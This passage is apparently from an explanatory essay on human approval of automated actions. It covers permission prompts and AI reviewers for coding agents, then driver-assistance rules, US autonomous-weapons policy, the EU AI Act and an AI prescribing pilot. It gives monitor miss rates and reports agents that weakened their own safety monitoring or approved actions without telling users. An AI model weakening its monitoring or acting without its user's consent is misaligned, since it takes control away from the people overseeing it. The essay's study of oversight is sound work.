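As with medication alerts, an approval rate like this may reflect good proposals or poor checking. A reviewer that examines every request may approve even more of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a separate OpenAI model, which can review Codex's requests in place of the user, approves about 99 percent.

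Claude Code's users do refuse other requests, and they rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully than shell commands, since ordinary language is easier to follow. But refusing a plan is also a normal way to ask for a different one, so many of these refusals probably had nothing to do with danger.

Commands can be hard for users to judge from a permission prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports fall into both groups. For example, a command that starts a script may look routine, but the user can't tell from the prompt what the script contains.

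Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so they may well have overstated how much they read.

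### Testing people with a dangerous command

Anthropic had a research vendor test how well people check permission prompts. The vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

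The students in the app store experiment did much better, but the researchers had told them exactly what to refuse. Anthropic's testers had no such list, and none of their own projects were at risk, so rational neglect could explain part of the poor result. A programmer working on a company's live database might be much more careful. Low stakes don't explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent as well, because the testers had as little to lose at the start of a session as at the end.

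If the testers recognized 80 percent of the dangerous commands they checked, they checked only about 17 percent of all the dangerous commands. In the window model's earlier example, management by consent did worse than a timed veto once operators approved more than about 40 percent of requests by reflex, and these testers approved far more than that. But many agents have no veto window to offer, and catching one dangerous command in seven is still better than letting every command run immediately.

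*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance for $12. One group was asked to approve every action. For another, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

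| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Time spent | Extra actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 60% |
| Model screens, user decides the rest | 10.0 | 120 s | 54% |
| User's standing rules | 10.9 | 129 s, including setup | 40% |

The standing rules blocked the least because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved 67 percent of the extra actions the agent asked about. People who had to approve every action approved only 40 percent of the extra ones. Perhaps setting rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment doesn't establish why they were more lenient.

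The screening model sent all seven extra actions to the user, and users approved 46 percent of them. A model that detects a problem therefore gives limited protection if the person who decides what to do tends to say yes. Some approvals were sensible, though. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call they hadn't requested but may have welcomed. Yan measured how well people kept the agent to its original task, which is a little different from how well they prevented harm.

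### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that people give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. They also interrupted more. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 percent. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

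Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent actively instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but interruptions rose by about the same proportion as automatic approval. If people interrupted only in sessions without prompts, and all sessions had the same number of turns, they would have interrupted about 25 percent of the turns in those sessions as beginners and 22 percent later on. This calculation is rough because people also interrupt sessions with prompts, but it shows that the figures are compatible with experienced users watching no more closely than beginners.

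Most interruptions probably weren't attempts to prevent harm. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, it asked the user to choose between approaches in 35 percent of cases and to approve an action in only 11 percent. These questions are useful because the agent can ask them even when the user isn't watching, but it can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed.

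The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a user can easily watch. But by early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes in late September, and few people will watch a screen of commands for that long. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69 percent of respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents at work and 40 percent said they let agents run with little monitoring, so some evidently do both, depending on the task.

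### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox restricts which files and network connections a program can use, and it works as well on the 200th command as on the first. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default without network access, in a sandbox that typically confines it to the current project, and it has to ask for approval to go beyond those limits.

Sandboxing eliminates most permission requests. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues give to illustrate Codex's use within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have needed a person's approval if users had been reviewing requests themselves.

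*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system with a similar boundary. Its agents can edit the user's project and data files without asking, but they must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory. They also ask before submitting any workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The window model supports this division, because the user can usually undo a wrong edit to a project file by restoring the old version.

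Sandboxes are inconvenient, however. Anthropic notes that users have to configure each new capability, and that tasks requiring network access are incompatible with the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues worry that frustrated users will switch to full access or write rules that allow far too much. A sandbox also allows unwanted changes within its limits as well as wanted ones. A person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others as well.

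### Letting another model approve

Both companies now let a second model answer the remaining requests. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox stays the same and only the reviewer changes. OpenAI says Codex's requests to control another desktop application still go to the user. Of the 720 requests in the snapshot, the reviewing model refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, so it stopped to ask the user about three requests instead of 720.

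Under this arrangement, the agent needs the reviewer's consent, and the person supervises mostly by exception. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October it announced an extension to most Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

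Auto mode lets the agent read files, edit the current project, and take any action that the user's narrower rules already allow, all without review. For other actions, a quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so it is somewhat independent of the agent's reasoning. If it blocks too many actions in a session, the user has to go back to approving actions by hand.

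The second check greatly reduces false alarms but also clears some actions that the first had rightly flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the complete system blocked fewer than one harmless action in 200. It missed about one in six real cases in which an agent had gone too far, but there were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. OpenAI's reviewer missed about one in ten artificial cases of the same kind. Both companies warn that their systems will sometimes approve actions they shouldn't.

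In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. The testers refused only six of the commands it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. This is strong evidence that auto mode was better than these testers at catching dangerous commands, but people who checked properly might have caught many more of those it missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

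Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have been doing different work in each, and because a model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption.

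When the reviewer missed a dangerous action, it had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Agents make similar mistakes about what users have agreed to. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two October incidents in which agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

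Users should also know when a model is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval," sometimes approved actions such as creating an email draft without asking or telling the user.

### Where the cockpit comparison holds

Pilots and AI agent users both face frequent harmless requests and machines that do more than expected. The interviewee whose agent changed extra projects was in a similar position to the 757 pilots who lost altitude restrictions when they approved a new runway.

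Reviewing an agent's finished work doesn't reliably catch mistakes either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified errors that made the automatic checks fail, but they often missed errors that passed those checks, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some had tested the code, but only in ways that couldn't have revealed the fault.

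Training is an important difference between pilots and users of agents. The airline crews in Mueller and Lozito's simulator had a procedure for checking each message and a second pilot to help. The people in Yan's experiment had neither, and many users of agents have no background in software. A flight management computer also has a limited set of functions, so pilots can learn over time which ones have side effects, but a coding agent can write and run a new program, so even an expert will face requests unlike any they have seen.

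Supervising several agents is harder still. If ten agents each asked for approval once every five minutes, the user would get a request every 30 seconds on average. The fastest prompts in the drone experiments came at that rate and worsened the operators' performance. Those operators had only one mission to think about, while ten agents may be working on unrelated projects. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who couldn't tell what even a single agent's helpers were doing.

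Agents are easier to supervise in one respect, because most of their work can wait. Unlike an airliner, which keeps flying while its pilots think, a coding agent can stop indefinitely, and a late answer usually only delays the work. Management by consent therefore adds little burden as long as the user is nearby. However, a user who leaves an agent to work overnight may find in the morning that it stopped after five minutes to ask about a harmless command, and will be tempted to turn the prompts off the next evening.

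## Laws and standards that choose between consent and exception

A programmer can turn off a coding agent's permission prompts in the settings. Drivers and missile crews have less choice, because regulators and defense ministries partly decide when the machine must wait for approval. A person's control under such a rule depends on what the machine does if they don't respond, how much time they have to object, and who is responsible for the result.

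### Who starts the lane change

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains in charge. It took effect on September 22, 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. Under the regulation, a driver can start a maneuver such as a lane change. The system can also propose one and wait for the driver to confirm it, which is management by consent. In a system-initiated maneuver, the car begins the maneuver by itself and a driver who disagrees has to stop it, which is management by exception.

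The regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets different duties depending on whether the system or the driver initiates a maneuver. The system must be designed to follow national traffic rules in the maneuvers it initiates, but when the driver initiates one, it only assists and doesn't ensure that the maneuver is legal. The regulation acknowledges that full compliance may be impossible for driver-confirmed and system-initiated maneuvers because traffic rules differ widely between countries. It states that "in either case, the responsibility remains with the driver."

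A driver who does nothing while the car makes an illegal lane change is therefore as responsible as one who asked for it. By Billings's reasoning, that is fair only if the driver could have prevented it. A driver can refuse a maneuver that needs confirmation by doing nothing, but to refuse one that the car starts, the driver has to notice it in time and then cancel it, steer or brake. If a car traveling at 120 kilometers per hour gave three seconds' notice (a figure chosen for illustration), it would cover 100 meters in that time. A driver already watching the mirrors could probably respond, but one looking at the navigation screen would spend much of that time finding out what was happening.

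This is why the regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver and warn them if they seem disengaged. But a camera can more easily detect whether the driver's eyes are on the road than whether the driver has judged the gap in the next lane.

Under the window model, confirmation is better for most lane changes. Suppose a missed lane change costs ten cents' worth of the driver's time and a collision costs $10,000. Consent is then better if more than about one in 100,000 unchecked lane changes would cause a collision. But a missed change costs much more when the lane is about to end, and a request for confirmation can distract the driver.

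Regulators have changed their position on system-initiated maneuvers more than once. An amendment proposed in 2025 and later adopted removed references to them because readers might misinterpret the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the responsible task force had not yet proposed approving such maneuvers. All 41 contracting parties present voted for the amendment.

Before its May 2026 session, the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft of further amendments that extended hands-off driving and system-initiated maneuvers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the draft's improvements to driver monitoring but warned that the extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. For the May session, the working party also received proposals on detecting disengaged drivers and on how maneuvers begin. Several versions of the regulation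 now coexist, so whether a car may change lanes without the driver's confirmation can depend on the version under which it was approved.

Norway's objection is sound because the less a driver has to do, the more likely the driver is to become complacent, and better monitoring has to compensate. The driver is still responsible for everything the car does.

### Targets that a person has selected

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) draws a similar line. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. This category includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can stop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous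 weapons with a human "in the loop" and operator-supervised weapons with a human "on the loop." Semi-autonomous weapons correspond to management by consent, and operator-supervised weapons to management by exception.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon consents to the target but not necessarily to the moment of firing. The weapon may track the target, time the shot and guide itself to the target. Even a "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that its seeker will find only the selected targets. The approval may be out of date by the time the weapon arrives. Just Security gives the example of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that was detected 20 minutes earlier and has since scattered. Under the directive, a particular formation counts as a target group, but a model of tank is too general. This doesn't settle whether the drones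 may now hunt for the tanks one by one.

The directive has a sensible fallback for some of these cases. Designers must make weapons complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the operator's intentions. If a weapon can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Outside those limits, then, even a weapon that otherwise acts alone needs the operator's consent to continue. The operator doesn't have to notice the problem first, but the weapon has to detect it. A clock and a map are enough to detect that it has run out of time or left the area, but not that the tanks in front of it belong to a different formation.

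For operator-supervised weapons, the directive requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." This describes an override, since the weapon may already have fired. If it has wasted one interceptor on a decoy, stopping it before it fires a second may be enough. But when the first shot could destroy an airliner, the operator can meet the standard only by stopping the weapon before it fires or diverting the missile in flight. The directive therefore implies a veto window for some weapons, but it sets no minimum time for an objection.

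Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in urgent cases. The approval is a form of consent with plenty of time for checking, but it covers a type of weapon and its intended use, not each shot.

Operator-supervised weapons don't need this review if they defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and if they target equipment, not people. The window model can justify letting such weapons fire without approval during a heavy attack, but it doesn't justify skipping the review. Their operators have the least time to catch a mistake, so their designs need at least as much checking beforehand as other weapons' designs do. The exemption also depends on what a weapon is meant to hit, which may differ from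 what it does hit. Patriot's automatic mode was meant for missiles when it killed a Navy pilot.

### "Always in the loop"

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said in June 2026 that, according to the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." That doesn't match the directive, which defines weapons that can engage targets without further human intervention and explains how to get them approved. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version also didn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

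The directive instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. The US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness in 2016 by saying that the right level depends on the circumstances. A vague standard is reasonable for a policy that has to cover both homing missiles and the defense of a warship, but an engineer can't use it to decide how long a system should wait for a veto before acting.

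Operators may have more control than a weapon's category suggests. Anduril, an American defense company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop," but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision to engage. Like Billings's flight computer, the drones could run under either arrangement, so a change of orders can turn management by consent into management by exception without any visible change to the weapon.

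The directive also doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that recommends targets, such as the system US forces were using when they attacked Iran. Such a recommendation can still largely determine what a person approves.

The official told NOTUS that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself." The directive likewise requires the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. A draft defense bill would go further by requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like.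 The bill would make clear who is responsible for a strike but wouldn't specify how much time that person should have to stop it.

On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. In a letter to the defense secretary a week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, worried about changes that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit the judgment of commanders and operators. Michael Horowitz, who led the previous update, was less worried because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons. The odds that a target is correct depend on the weapon's reliability and also on who else is in the area, as the Patriot crews discovered.

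### An agreement to write rules

Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to develop international rules for autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The talks now have until 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to start negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

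"Human control" could mean approving each target, being able to stop an attack, or only setting limits before launch. A text that requires human control without defining it would let governments choose the weakest of these meanings. Vague wording is fairly likely because the talks take place under a convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A country that relies on automatic missile defense is unlikely to accept a rule requiring approval for every shot.

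Governments might find it easier to agree on different rules for different targets. They could require a person to approve attacks on people but allow a weapon to intercept missiles unless somebody stops it. The American exemption from senior review already makes a similar distinction. Such a rule would also have to cover how the weapon identifies its target.

### A stop button for high-risk AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely with a button or something similar.

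In most cases, the article doesn't specify whether to use management by consent or by exception. A hiring program could comply by waiting for a recruiter to confirm each rejection, or by sending the rejection at midnight unless the recruiter objects. The article also sets no minimum time for objecting, and a stop button can't recall a rejection that the program has already sent.

Remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, is subject to a stricter rule. An organization may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. If each person catches 80 percent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss 4 percent. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same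 mistake, so the benefit is probably smaller.

Under Article 14, the system must also come with what overseers need to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automation. Awareness alone probably won't help much, since the students in the app store experiment accepted many risky apps even though they still knew which permissions were dangerous.

The Act is stronger on who is responsible for oversight. It places duties on the companies that provide high-risk systems and the organizations that use them. Those that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer, unlike a driver, can lengthen a deadline or hire a second reviewer, so it makes sense to hold the employer responsible for whether reviewers are able to check the system's work.

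The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Prescriptions that a doctor reads later

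A pilot program in Utah moves away from consent in stages. Since October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has issued new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

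Only the first stage is management by consent. The later stages are neither management by consent nor management by exception, because the physician's silence doesn't affect whether the prescription goes through. By the time the physician reads the decision, the patient may already be using the cream. A prompt reviewer can still override the rest of the treatment by telling the patient to stop, but the main purpose of review after the fact is to find out how good the system is.

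If physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 percent. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent. Both figures assume the physicians notice every error. If they noticed only half, the limits would double, and if they approved the first 100 prescriptions without really checking them, the first stage would provide very little evidence about the error rate.

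Weekly samples find common faults more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks ten. If 1 percent are wrong, two patients a week receive a bad prescription, and the sample has only about a 10 percent chance of including either prescription. If a software update makes 20 percent wrong, the first week's sample has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one, but 40 patients will have received a bad prescription by then.

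This is probably acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do lasting harm. It would be much harder to justify for a drug that can cause serious injury with the first dose, however good the system's record was.

### What a named approver adds

Many policymakers respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to take part in its decisions. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this the "MABA-MABA trap." The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at." Policymakers who fall into the trap expect adding a human to the machine to give them the strengths of both, but the combination has problems of its own, such as complacency.

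The three law professors take no position on whether people or algorithms should make any particular decision, and admit that they generally can't agree with each other about it. They advise regulating the whole system of human and machine, including its design, the person's working conditions and the organization around them. They point to railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices as areas where regulators have done this successfully.

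They also want policymakers to decide what the person is for. Someone may be there to correct errors, take over when the machine fails, slow the process down, treat the people affected with dignity, or be accountable. A "warm body" may be there mainly to preserve a human job. These roles need different arrangements. Someone correcting errors needs independent information and time to use it, while someone there to treat a patient kindly may need neither.

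Crootof and colleagues use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what not to do. The final Act addresses part of their criticism by requiring organizations to give overseers training, authority and support, but it still lets the designers and users of each system decide how much time overseers have for checking.

A good reply to their argument is that a named approver supports accountability even when that person adds little control. After a harmful decision, investigators can ask the approver what was on the screen and why the decision seemed right. An approver who expects such questions also has a reason to check, which could counteract rational neglect. This is an advantage over letting decisions go through unless someone objects, because it may then be unclear whether anybody was watching.

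But naming an approver doesn't give that person more time or better evidence. An approver who has neither may become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over, and one who fears blame may start refusing good proposals. A law could instead make a named executive or commander accountable by requiring them to sign for the whole arrangement, including how many requests each operator gets, how long each check takes, and how many planted errors the operators catch. That person would have months to examine the evidence and could change the veto window if it proved too short.
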